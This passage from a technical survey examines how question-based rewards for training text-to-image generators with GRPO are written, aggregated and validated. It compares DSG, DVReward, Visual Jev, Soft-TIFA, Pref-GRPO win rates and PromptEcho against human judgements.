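Cho and colleagues measured coverage for DSG. Experts compared its questions with facts that people had extracted from the same 30 prompts. The questions covered all of those facts, and 92.2% of the questions corresponded to one of them. An automatic check with GPT-3.5 on 160 prompts found that the questions covered 96.0% of the facts and that 98.3% of the questions corresponded to one. Some mismatches are matters of interpretation. For a table topped with luggage and purses, DSG generated a separate question about whether the purses were on the table, which the human annotators had treated as implied. A more serious mismatch came from a prompt about giraffes "in their enclosure". DSG turned the word "their" into a question about whether the enclosure belongs to the giraffes, which can't be answered from a picture.

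The prompts in that test were mostly short captions. Those in the Arena-T2I Hard benchmark average about 430 words and have about 30 questions each, or one for every 14 words, while the seven-word prompt about the ship has three semantic questions. Long prompts contain more words that need no question, so this difference doesn't prove that any questions are missing. But DSG's perfect coverage on short captions is weak evidence of good coverage on prompts this long. Ban and colleagues state that no human annotators audited the 182,230 training questions. People labeled 1,810 question-picture pairs for Arena-T2I Hard, but those labels test whether the judge answers correctly, not whether the questions are the right ones.

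Another published checklist leaves out some of its prompt's details. An Arena user wanted a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, at 300 DPI with a half-inch margin. Gemini wrote 16 questions, none of them about the 300 DPI, and changed the half-inch margin to "a visible margin", so a much wider or narrower one would also pass. These omissions are sensible, because a judge can't measure print dimensions from an image.

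The weights are harder to defend, because the charms account for nine of the 16 questions and symmetry for one. Each of the four kinds of charm has one question about whether it is present and one about whether it is part of the mandala, and the skulls have a third about their size. None of these questions is an exact duplicate. The imbalance comes from following the rules correctly, since a requirement that names four objects produces more questions than one that applies to the whole picture.

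Extra lists of questions can duplicate requirements. Ban and colleagues also have Gemini write constraint questions, which are meant to catch unwanted additions. For the colouring page, one of these covers the portrait format, the symmetry, all four charms and the repeating patterns at once, so it is not atomic, and it repeats requirements from the first list. DVReward has a similar overlap. Two of the five quality questions about the ship repeat the requirements for its blue colour and movement, which therefore count in both the semantic and quality averages.

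A language model can look for duplicate questions, but it makes mistakes too. GPT-3.5 missed that "is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" check the same fact. For a prompt about an ostrich standing on a couch, it wrongly treated "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as duplicates.

### How much the writing matters

Better questions do not always produce better scores. Cho and colleagues compared three question writers by how well the resulting scores tracked people's ratings of pictures from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlations:

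| Judge | TIFA | VQ²A | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-large | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| PaLI | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

DSG's questions gave clearly better results when PaLI or mPLUG-large answered them. With Instruct-BLIP, the source of the questions hardly mattered, and TIFA's did slightly better despite their duplicates. How much careful questions help therefore depends on the model that answers them, and all three models are now old.

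Huang and colleagues provide evidence from training. They had Qwen3-235B-A22B merge each DVReward list into at most ten questions and trained BAGEL with the shorter lists. The results on TIIF-Bench changed by less than one point, but those on GenEval fell considerably:

| BAGEL | GenEval overall | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 84.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Trained with merged questions | 81.1 | 63.0 | 71.8 |
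| Trained with all questions | 85.0 | 74.3 | 82.5 |

With merged questions, the trained generator did worse on spatial relations than it had before training. Huang and colleagues conclude that merging weakens the signal for individual relations and attributes. That is plausible, and the 11-point difference on spatial relations is much larger than the differences between graded and 0/1 answers. But the language model may also have dropped some requirements when it merged the lists, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of compound questions.

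In Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues had a different language model, GPT-5.4, write new question lists for all 310 benchmark prompts, then rescored the same 11 generators with the same judge. Every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved by more than one place in the ranking. A score of 0.80 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question list produced it, though the ranking is fairly stable.

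That stability may not carry over to training. Each generator's score is an average over 310 prompts, so a bad question in one list has little effect on it. But GRPO compares a dozen or so pictures made from a single prompt, and the differences between them are often much smaller, so one bad question can change which picture gets the highest reward.

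## How are the answers combined, and what does the rule favour?

GRPO needs one reward per picture, so the software has to combine the judge's yes-probabilities into a single number. The choice of formula matters because generators often meet most of a prompt's requirements but not all. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people checked pictures against prompts with three to ten parts, such as objects, colours and positions. The best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the parts right, but it got every part right for only 35.8% of the prompts. Most of its pictures would score fairly high if the reward averaged the answers, but low if it required every part to be right.

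### The formulas in use

Write p₁, p₂, …, p_N for the judge's answers to the N questions about a picture. Visual Jev uses the arithmetic mean:

reward = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ÷ N

Dividing by N stops prompts with many questions from earning larger rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high scores on some requirements can partly make up for failure on a critical one.

The geometric mean multiplies the answers and takes the N-th root:

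reward = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Kamath and colleagues proposed both means as versions of a metric called Soft-TIFA. The arithmetic version estimates how many parts of a prompt a generator gets right, and the geometric version, Soft-TIFA-GM, comes closer to measuring whether it gets the whole prompt right. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses Soft-TIFA-GM because one unmet requirement can spoil a picture. It uses the metric to choose among finished pictures, not to train a generator.

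Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LatentUM*, train with the product, which leaves out the root:

reward = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

LatentUM both generates and interprets images, and its own image-understanding part scores the images it generates. For the prompt "five black teddy bears", the multiple-choice questions cover how many teddy bears there are (0 to 10), what colour the teddy bear is (ten options) and whether there is a teddy bear. Each p is the probability of the correct option, rescaled so that the listed options sum to 1. Jin and colleagues call the product of these probabilities "intentionally strict", since an image scores high only if it meets all the requirements.

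Another approach is to average the answers within each category of question, such as existence or position, and then average the category scores. A category with ten questions then counts as much as a category with one. Li and colleagues tested this category mean, along with a mixture that gives extra weight to the worst category:

mixture = 0.75 × category mean + 0.25 × lowest category score

*PRISM* (2026) also counts the weakest score separately. Its reward combines a picture's overall distance from ideal scores for meaning, aesthetics and preference with its largest shortfall on any one of them. However, *PRISM* uses this reward to train a model that rewrites prompts, not the image generator itself.

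### Two pictures, opposite rankings

Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog on a bench". Picture A clearly shows a brown dog standing beside a bench. Picture B is so dim that the judge is unsure about everything.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Is there a bench? | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Is the dog brown? | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Is the dog on the bench? | 0.10 | 0.72 |
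| **Arithmetic mean** | **0.738** | 0.720 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.541 | **0.720** |
| **Product** | 0.086 | **0.269** |
| **Category mean** | 0.667 | **0.720** |

The arithmetic mean ranks A higher, and the other three rank B higher. The category mean differs from the arithmetic mean here because the two existence questions share a category while the failed question has its own, so the failed question counts for a third of the score instead of a quarter.

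The right ranking depends on what the reward is for. If the judge is calibrated, the arithmetic mean is the expected share of requirements that the picture meets, and A is slightly ahead. If the answers are also independent, the product is the chance that the picture meets all the requirements. A has almost no chance of meeting them all, while B might be a correct picture that is hard to see.

However, independence is a strong assumption. The judge's doubts about B all come from the poor light. If the four answers are either all right or all wrong, the chance that B meets every requirement is 0.72, much higher than the 0.27 obtained by multiplying the probabilities.

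The geometric mean and the product always rank pictures from the same prompt in the same order, because taking the N-th root of each reward doesn't change the order. They can still train the generator differently, because GRPO also uses the distances between rewards. Suppose a prompt has 30 questions and a group has three pictures, which score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 on every question:

| Score on every question | Geometric mean | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
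|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | +1.07 | 0.215 | +1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.27 | 0.042 | −0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.34 | 0.001 | −0.92 |

GRPO makes the middle picture more likely when the answers are combined with a geometric mean, but less likely when they are multiplied together. On long question lists, the product gives most of the credit to the very best pictures in a group.

### DVReward's square root

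DVReward has two groups of questions, semantic and quality. The software averages each group's answers arithmetically and combines the two averages:

reward = √(mean semantic score × mean quality score)

Huang and colleagues describe this as a geometric mean, but it is the geometric mean of only two group averages, so a failed requirement can still be outweighed by the others in its group. If pictures A and B from the example both had a quality score of 0.90, A would get 0.815 and B would get 0.805, ranking them in the same order as the plain arithmetic mean.

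Better quality can also make up for missing content. Suppose a prompt has 20 semantic questions. One picture fails one question outright and passes the rest, so its semantic score is 0.95. With a quality score of 0.90, its reward is 0.925. Another picture passes all 20 but has a quality score of 0.80, so its reward is only 0.894.

The square root makes a noticeable difference only when the two averages are far apart. When they are 0.95 and 0.90, the square root and an ordinary mean both give 0.925. When they are 0.90 and 0.10, the square root gives 0.30 and the mean gives 0.50. DVReward therefore penalises an attractive picture of entirely the wrong thing, or a badly deformed picture of the right thing, but lowers the score only slightly for one missing detail.

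The formula also gives the two groups equal weight however many questions each has. The blue ship prompt has three semantic questions and five quality questions. If all the other answers are 1, failing one semantic question lowers the reward to 0.82, while failing one quality question lowers it to 0.89.

Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL with and without the quality questions. Adding them raised the TIIF-Bench score from 76.3 to 78.7 for short prompts and from 77.7 to 79.5 for long ones, and left GenEval almost unchanged (87.3 and 87.4). This supports asking about quality but doesn't show that the square root works better than an ordinary average of the two scores.

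### What strict rules cost

A strict rule magnifies the judge's mistakes as well as the generator's. Suppose a picture meets all ten requirements, and the judge gives 0.95 on nine questions but wrongly gives 0.05 on the tenth. A weaker picture in the same group gets 0.80 on every question.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good picture, one wrong answer | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
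| Weaker picture, no wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Only the arithmetic mean still ranks the good picture first. At least one such mistake becomes more likely as lists grow. If a judge wrongly answers "no" on 5% of the requirements a picture meets, and its mistakes are independent, a picture that meets every requirement has a 34% chance of at least one wrong "no" on eight questions, the average list length in Visual Jev. The chance rises to 60% with 18 questions, about the average in Arena's training checklists.

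A mistake by the judge does much less harm if it affects every picture in the group equally than if it affects only some of them. An equal mistake lowers all the rewards by the same amount under the arithmetic mean, or by the same factor under the product and geometric mean, and neither changes the advantages.

Comparing pictures within a group also limits another problem with the product, which is that it shrinks as the number of questions grows. A picture with 0.95 on every question gets 0.81 for four questions, 0.60 for ten and 0.21 for 30. This makes rewards from different prompts hard to compare, and a product from a long list could almost vanish when added to another reward. Within a group, though, every picture has the same number of questions, so the overall size of the rewards has almost no effect on the advantages. (Some versions of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation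 to avoid dividing by zero, which starts to matter if the rewards become extremely small.)

LatentUM shows that training with a product as the reward can work. Jin and colleagues drew 16 samples per prompt and kept the judge frozen. On GenEval 2, the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA rose from 68.1 to 72.9, and the geometric version rose from 21.4 to 31.3. A reward that requires everything at once would be expected to raise the geometric version more. But these gains are relative to the model before this training, so they don't show whether an arithmetic mean would have done as well. On the original GenEval, counting rose from 0.72 to 0.85, but colour fell from 0.91 to 0.87.

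### Testing the rules against people

Li and colleagues compared three rules on pictures that people had already ranked. For each pair in which a person preferred one picture, they checked whether the rule gave that picture the higher score. They used a small development set to choose a rule and a separate validation set to check the choice:

| Rule | Development: 8 tasks, 48 pairs | Validation: 21 tasks, 126 pairs |
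|---|---|---|
| Mean over all questions | 68.75% | 63.49% |
| Category mean | 68.75% | 65.08% |
| Mixture with the worst category | 66.67% | 65.08% |

The mean over all questions and the category mean tied on the development set, and a tie-breaking order fixed in advance selected the mean over all questions. On the validation set, that rule agreed with people on 80 of the 126 pairs, and the other two rules each agreed on 82. Pairs from the same task share pictures, so the 126 pairs provide less information than 126 separate comparisons would. Li and colleagues say that the sample is too small to establish which rule is best. The test did not include the geometric mean or the product.

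Choosing the top picture is a harder test than ordering pairs. In 10 of the 21 validation tasks (47.62%), the picture with the highest mean score over all questions had a severe identity error, such as showing the wrong person. This may be partly because high scores on some questions offset low scores on others, but the judge may also have missed the error, and in some tasks every available picture was unacceptable.

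Two studies offer some evidence for the geometric mean, though neither used the combined scores to train an image generator. In the GenEval 2 study, it agreed with people slightly better than the arithmetic mean did, but a picture counted as correct only if every part was correct, which favours the stricter rule. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for combining scores of the individual steps in a model's reasoning about an image. The geometric mean was best or nearly best at picking one answer out of eight, though the improvements did not depend much on the choice of rule.

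### When small differences become large advantages

Whichever rule produces the rewards, GRPO magnifies small differences between them when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that this step is a root cause of reward hacking. A scoring model often gives nearly identical scores to similar pictures from the same prompt, so its noise or bias can produce large advantages. They call this an *illusory advantage*.

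Their mathematical argument starts by writing a picture's advantage as d ÷ σ, where d is the distance of its reward from the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation. Since σ is the same for every picture in the group, it can be moved outside the sum in the GRPO update (leaving out clipping and the KL penalty):

update = (1 ÷ σ) × average of (d × gradient of the probability ratio)

They conclude that the size of the update is proportional to 1 ÷ σ, so a group with very similar rewards produces an especially large update. That would be true if d stayed the same while σ shrank, but σ is calculated from the values of d, so the two shrink together. The average square of the advantages is therefore always 1, unless all the rewards are equal.

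A group of pictures with nearly identical rewards changes the generator about as much as a group with clear differences, even though the evidence for preferring one picture over another is much weaker. Suppose a picture's reward varies by about 0.01 for reasons unrelated to the prompt. This noise hardly matters when one picture in the group misses a requirement and loses 0.10, but it may be all that separates the pictures when every one meets every requirement. Groups of the second kind become more common as the generator improves.

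A stricter aggregation rule doesn't solve the problem. If two pictures score 0.97 and 0.98 on each of 30 questions, multiplying the scores gives 0.40 and 0.55, a much larger gap. But GRPO divides by a correspondingly larger standard deviation, so in a group of just these two pictures the advantages are −1 and +1 with either rule.

Normalisation has a similar effect when a question-based reward is only one part of the total. Ban and colleagues combine a preference score, a checklist score for faithfulness to the prompt and a score for the constraint questions. The scores have different scales, so before combining them, the researchers subtract each score's mean over the current batch of pictures and divide by its standard deviation. Without this step, preference scores that vary by 2 points would almost completely outweigh checklist scores that vary by 0.1. Normalisation makes both vary by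 the same amount. But it does this even when the pictures in a batch barely differ on the checklist, which magnifies those tiny differences.

### Replacing scores with comparisons

The remedy in Pref-GRPO is to compare pictures directly. A judge called UnifiedReward-Think looks at two pictures from the same group and picks the better one. After it has compared all the pairs, each picture's reward is its win rate:

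win rate = comparisons won ÷ (number of pictures in the group − 1)

GRPO then converts the win rates into advantages as usual. CaPO also trains on win rates, but estimates them from scores given to each picture separately.

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates give more stable advantages than scores because they are more spread out. The spread alone can't be what helps, because GRPO rescales it. If the judge consistently ranks all eight pictures in one of their groups, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the advantages always run from −1.53 to +1.53, even if the pictures are almost indistinguishable. Comparisons can still help, because a judge may be better at choosing between two similar pictures than at scoring each accurately, as Wang and colleagues also argue. Win rates also ignore the size of each gap, so one extreme score can't dominate the group.

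They tested the method by training FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts. For comparison, they trained it separately on three other rewards: HPSv2, a model of human preferences; HPSv2 combined with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text; and UnifiedReward, which scores one picture at a time. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks one to five specific points in each picture. T2I-CompBench is an independent benchmark, and the aesthetic score comes from a model that none of the training runs used.

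| FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.30 | 48.17 | 6.13 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 58.77 | 46.77 | 6.20 |
| Trained on HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 49.18 | 6.25 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 50.20 | 6.31 |
| Trained on win rates | 69.46 | 51.85 | 6.52 |

Win rates gave the best result in every column. On UniGenBench, the largest gains over training on UnifiedReward were in text rendering (34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (32.05 to 44.09). The overall gain was 5.84 points on UniGenBench, whose prompts come from the same process as the training prompts, but only 1.65 points on T2I-CompBench.

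Training on HPSv2 made the pictures oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues report neither fault when win rates were the reward. The aesthetic score rose in all four training runs, so it did not reveal these faults.

UnifiedReward-Think is a different model from UnifiedReward, so the main comparison changes the judge as well as the kind of reward, and the results don't isolate the effect of comparing pictures. A preference score can rise when a picture merely becomes darker or more saturated, but changing the colours is less likely to raise the score for a question about whether a dog is on a bench. Question-based rewards may therefore cause less of this kind of drift, though these experiments don't test that, because none of the competing rewards was question-based.

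## Is it better to ask many questions or to judge the whole prompt at once?

Writing questions for every prompt takes effort before training, and answering them takes extra computation during it. This extra work is justified only if a question-based reward works better than asking the judge once about the whole prompt. Experiments rarely test this directly, because they tend to change both the number of questions and the way the judge answers. The software either reads a probability from the judge or has the judge write its answer, such as a grade from 0 to 10.

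| | Judge writes a grade or an answer | Software reads a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt at once | VIEScore | VQAScore |
| Many questions | TIFA, Arena's checklists | DVReward, Visual Jev, Soft-TIFA |

VIEScore, a metric that Max Ku and colleagues published in 2024, prompts a vision-language model to write grades for a picture and give its reasons. Comparing VIEScore with DVReward changes both choices at once, so either could explain a difference in the results.

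Developers can also mix methods. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes a reward that averages 0/1 answers to sub-questions. *WeLM-Image* (2026) checks the prompt against a list of separate criteria, but uses one judge to compare whole pictures for aesthetics and another to look for signs that a picture is artificial, such as plastic-looking textures.

### The case for each approach

Judging the whole prompt at once takes only one call to the judge per picture. It also keeps the relations between parts of the prompt. For "a man in a red hat holds a dog", separate questions about the hat and the dog can miss whether the man in the hat is the one holding the dog, but a question that contains the whole sentence keeps that link. Whole-prompt judging also avoids the errors of a question list, which can omit a requirement, count it twice or add one that isn't in the prompt, such as steam whenever there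 is a cup of coffee.

A single yes-or-no question about the whole prompt is too crude when the prompt is long. In Kamath and colleagues' human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got everything right for 58% of three-part prompts but only 4% of ten-part prompts. For a ten-part prompt, the correct answer to "Does this image show all of this?" is therefore "no" for almost every picture in a group, whether the picture gets nine parts right or two. A judge that always answered correctly and with full confidence would give almost all of them the same reward, leaving GRPO almost no differences to learn from. Whole-prompt yes-probabilities can still work as rewards because the judge's probability tends to fall gradually as more parts go wrong, but this depends on the judge not applying the question strictly.

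Separate questions distinguish a picture with nine correct parts from one with two, even if the judge is strict, and they show where a picture went wrong. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a picture FLUX.1-dev made for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The judge gave about 0.99 to the expected answer on five of the seven questions, which covered the objects' presence, colour, material and positions. It gave almost zero to the expected counts of four bicycles and three cows. Anyone can check those two answers by counting the objects in the picture. The seven scores have an arithmetic mean of 0.71 and a geometric mean of 0.01.

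Asking separate questions can also reveal faults in the judge that a single score for the whole prompt would hide. Across four strong generators, people accepted 65.0% of the requested actions, such as one animal chasing another, but the judge's average score for questions about these actions was 31.4%. A developer who sees this gap can reword the questions or replace the judge.

### Agreement with people

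GenEval 2 offers the most detailed comparison of these methods as measurements. Its 800 prompts come from templates, with 100 prompts at each length from three to ten parts. For half of the prompts, annotators marked each part as right or wrong in pictures from eight generators. One person judged each picture, after a pilot with 200 pictures in which all three people agreed 91% of the time. A picture counted as correct only if every part was right.

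The comparison uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the metric gives a randomly chosen correct picture a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. If two correct pictures score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%.

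The table shows the AUROC of four metrics with four different judges, for pictures made from both original and rewritten prompts:

| Judge | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

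With Qwen3-VL, the judge that Kamath and colleagues recommend, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA is 2.1 points ahead of VQAScore. TIFA also asks many questions, but it counts written answers as right or wrong and is slightly behind VQAScore, so asking many questions was not enough by itself. The arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA is only 0.6 points ahead of VQAScore, and on pictures from the original prompts it is behind, at 92.8% against 93.5%. Much of the geometric version's advantage therefore comes from the geometric mean, which this strict standard favours.

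The benefit of splitting the prompt also depends on the judge. Geometric Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore shrinks from 6.0 points with Qwen2-VL to 4.9 with Qwen2.5-VL and 2.1 with Qwen3-VL, because whole-prompt judging improves faster with the newer models. VQAScore is ahead with GPT-4o, but Kamath and colleagues point out that this result is hard to interpret because it is unclear exactly what OpenAI's interface returns as GPT-4o's probabilities. Still, splitting the prompt might become less useful as judges improve.

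The benchmark's design also favours asking many questions. Soft-TIFA builds its questions from the same templates as the prompts, so they have no gaps or duplicates. A language model that writes questions for ordinary prompts can't guarantee this. The annotators also judged the pictures part by part, much as Soft-TIFA does. People who gave one verdict on the whole picture might have overlooked different errors.

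A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good reward either, because it compares pictures from different prompts, while GRPO compares pictures from the same one. Long prompts fail much more often than short ones, so a metric can get a high AUROC just by giving long prompts lower scores. The success rates that Kamath and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at each prompt length imply that a score based only on the number of parts in the prompt, with fewer parts scoring higher, would have an AUROC of about 75% on Gemini's pictures. That score would be the same for every picture in a GRPO group, so it would be useless as a reward. The real metrics do depend on the pictures, but a difference of two points in AUROC may not carry over to comparisons within a group.

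Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *REVEALER*, provide a comparison that leaves out probabilities altogether. They used GPT-4o as the judge for both TIFA and VIEScore on four datasets with human labels. The table gives rank correlations with those labels, multiplied by 100, and the accuracy of right-or-wrong verdicts in brackets:

| Dataset | TIFA (many questions) | VIEScore (written grade) |
|---|---|---|
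| EvalMuse-40K | 67.9 (81.7%) | 65.3 (80.2%) |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.2 (84.1%) | 69.2 (82.9%) |
| RichHF | 63.9 (77.9%) | 65.8 (79.1%) |
| MHaluBench | 65.8 (80.7%) | 67.8 (81.7%) |

Each method does better on two datasets, and the differences are small. When the judge writes its answers, splitting the prompt into questions has no consistent advantage on these datasets.

### Judges and newer generators

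Kamath and colleagues also argue that whole-prompt scores drift away from human judgement as generators change. They calculated AUROC separately for each of the eight generators, using judges from August 2024 (Qwen2-VL), January 2025 (Qwen2.5-VL) and September 2025 (Qwen3-VL). With VQAScore, a judge's scores matched human judgements well for images from generators older than the judge, but increasingly poorly for images from newer ones. The decline was smaller with the geometric version of Soft-TIFA.

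They suggest that a judge may work better on an unfamiliar kind of picture when the question is simple, but add that Soft-TIFA could drift in the same way over a longer period. The pattern might also arise because newer generators make fewer obvious mistakes, which makes their incorrect pictures harder to tell from correct ones. This may affect a single question about ten things more than ten separate questions.

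If the finding holds, it matters for training, because reinforcement learning also changes the kind of pictures a generator makes. However, the eight generators in this study did not train on these judges' scores. Training is a harder test of a judge, because the generator changes in whatever direction raises the judge's score.

### AlphaGRPO's comparison of rewards

Huang and colleagues decided to use questions in AlphaGRPO after their pilot with the two pictures of a tree and a bench. The wrong picture got a yes-probability of 0.592 and the right one 0.914. When the same judge graded the pictures with VIEScore, both received 0.848. That is the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.9, which fits VIEScore's usual practice of combining a content grade with a quality grade. The judge probably gave both pictures the same two whole-number grades.

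The pilot is better evidence for reading a probability instead of a written grade than for splitting prompts into questions. Huang and colleagues take it as evidence for questions over a score for the whole picture, but the prompt contains little more than the one relation they asked about, a tree partially hiding a bench. A VQAScore question about the whole prompt would have been almost the same question. The pilot also involves just one pair of pictures, and the question was about the detail that differed between them.

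The training experiment is more informative. Huang and colleagues trained two generators with different rewards and tested them on TIIF-Bench and GenEval. The rewards included VIEScore and DVReward, which used the same judge, and PickScore, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, which are models that other researchers trained on human preferences.

| Generator and reward | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
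|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium**, before this training | 74.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| PickScore | 77.6 | 76.3 | 80.4 |
| VIEScore | 76.2 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| DVReward | 79.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 |
| **BAGEL**, before this training | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| VIEScore | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| DVReward | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

DVReward gave the best result on every score for Stable Diffusion. For BAGEL, it was the only reward that raised all three scores, but it came slightly behind UnifiedReward and VIEScore on short prompts. VIEScore raised some scores and lowered others for each generator.

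The table has no row for a yes-probability about the whole prompt from the same judge, so it can't show how much of DVReward's advantage comes from splitting the prompt. The separate experiment in which Huang and colleagues rounded each answer to 0 or 1 gives a partial answer for BAGEL. Each cell below lists the scores for short prompts, long prompts and GenEval:

| | Written grade or 0/1 answers | Yes-probabilities |
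|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 79.1 / 77.9 / 81.7 | not tested |
| Many questions | 79.0 / 78.9 / 84.0 | 78.9 / 79.5 / 85.1 |

Going from VIEScore to 0/1 questions changed the scores by −0.1, +1.0 and +2.3. Switching from 0/1 answers to yes-probabilities made a smaller difference. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the questions rather than the probabilities, though the questions could have helped just by producing fewer ties, since the average of several dozen 0/1 answers is a much finer scale than a pair of whole-number grades. The number of questions also seems to matter. With the merged lists of at most ten questions, the GenEval score was 81.1, slightly lower than with VIEScore.

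GenEval is also poorly suited to measuring differences this small, because its object detector often fails to recognise objects in newer generators' pictures. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, people accepted 95.1% of the pictures BAGEL made from rewritten prompts, while the detector accepted only 86.1%. A reward that makes objects look more typical could therefore raise the GenEval score by a point or two without making more pictures correct.

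Huang and colleagues had three annotators compare pictures from BAGEL before and after AlphaGRPO training, using 200 prompts written by real users. The annotators judged that the trained version followed the prompt better in 36.5% of comparisons and the original in 25.5%, and called the rest ties. This supports the claim that DVReward improves a generator, but the annotators saw no pictures from a generator trained with VIEScore or any other reward.

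### A small trained judge against a large untrained one

Li and colleagues compared Visual Jev with a written grade as training rewards. For the written grade, Qwen3.5-27B gave each picture two scores from 0 to 5, one for following the instructions and one for matching the reference subjects. The reward was the sum of the two scores divided by ten. Visual Jev averaged the yes-probabilities from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, which Li and colleagues had trained for the task. Both runs used the same 200 tasks and lasted 30 updates.

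They tested the generators on 897 tasks from a benchmark called MICo-Bench, with GPT-5.4 as the examiner. It graded each picture from 0 to 10 on four qualities, which a formula combined into a score out of 100:

score = √(naturalness × freedom from artefacts) × √(instruction following × subject similarity)

| Generator | Objects | People | People with objects | Rebuilt scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
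| Before this training | 41.19 | 51.05 | 37.81 | 40.70 | 41.78 |
| Trained on written grades (27B judge) | 49.82 | 60.90 | 49.71 | 49.75 | 51.84 |
| Trained on Visual Jev (4B judge) | 50.26 | 61.24 | 51.46 | 49.66 | 52.50 |

If the four grades for a picture were equal, an overall score of 41.78 would correspond to about 6.5 on each, 51.84 to 7.20 and 52.50 to 7.25. Training with either reward clearly raised the score, but which reward was used mattered very little. The largest gap between the two rewards, 1.75 points, was for people interacting with objects, where questions about whether the right person is holding the right object should help most. Li and colleagues ran each method only once and don't claim that the gap is statistically significant.

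The comparison also changes the judge's size, its training, the number of questions and the way the judge answers, all at once. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, proposed the labels for training the small judge and graded the final pictures. If its grading favors certain kinds of pictures, Visual Jev had more opportunity to learn that preference than the 27B judge did. Still, the result shows that a small judge with suitable training can replace one almost seven times its size without an obvious loss.

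Li and colleagues also tried written grades on the 126 validation pairs that they had used to compare aggregation rules:

| Scoring method | Agreement on pairs | Top picture is also the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Written grade, 4B judge without this training | 59.13% | 32.54% |
| Written grade, 27B judge | 60.32% | 39.29% |
| Visual Jev | 63.49% | 42.86% |

Visual Jev's lead over the 27B judge is four pairs out of 126. To estimate the uncertainty, Li and colleagues recalculated the difference many times on random resamples of the tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from −8.33 to +16.67 percentage points, so either method could be better. In the tasks with at least one acceptable picture, Visual Jev ranked the person's favourite picture first 33.33% of the time, compared with 37.50% for the 27B judge.

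The small judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.24% on single questions, far better than Visual Jev did at choosing between pictures. A judge can answer nearly every question correctly and still rank pictures poorly if its few errors involve the details that separate the best pictures, or if people care about things the questions don't cover.

One published case shows the kind of error that separate questions can expose. For a prompt about a musical instrument and a device connected to it, the 27B judge gave its highest score to a picture that a person had ranked last. Visual Jev's answers for that picture included low yes-probabilities for whether the device was the right one and whether it was connected to the instrument. Li and colleagues picked this case afterwards as a success, so it doesn't show how often questions expose such errors.

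### A whole-prompt reward without a question

A judge can also assess a whole prompt without answering any question about it. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, give the judge a picture and the instruction "Describe this image in detail." They don't let it write a description. Instead, the software supplies the original prompt as if it were the judge's reply, and reads how probable the judge considered each token:

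reward = average of log P(token | picture, instruction, earlier tokens of the prompt)

Suppose the prompt is "three brown dogs" and each word is one token. For a picture with three dogs, the judge might give the words probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. The logarithms are −1.20, −0.69 and −0.11, which average −0.67. For a picture with two dogs, the probability of "three" might fall to 0.05. The average is then −1.27, so the first picture gets the higher reward.

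Some prompts contain unusual words that are improbable whatever the picture shows. This doesn't distort comparisons within a group, because every picture is scored on the same prompt. Each token's log-probability is its log-probability given the earlier text alone, plus the change due to the picture. The first term is the same for every picture in the group, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean.

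The reward is also the logarithm of a geometric mean, taken over tokens instead of questions. A word that clearly contradicts the picture can therefore lower it considerably. But a wrong count in a 300-word prompt affects only one or two tokens out of several hundred, and small changes in the others may outweigh it. The weights come from the prompt's wording instead of anyone's choice, so a requirement described in more words counts for more if the picture affects how likely those words are.

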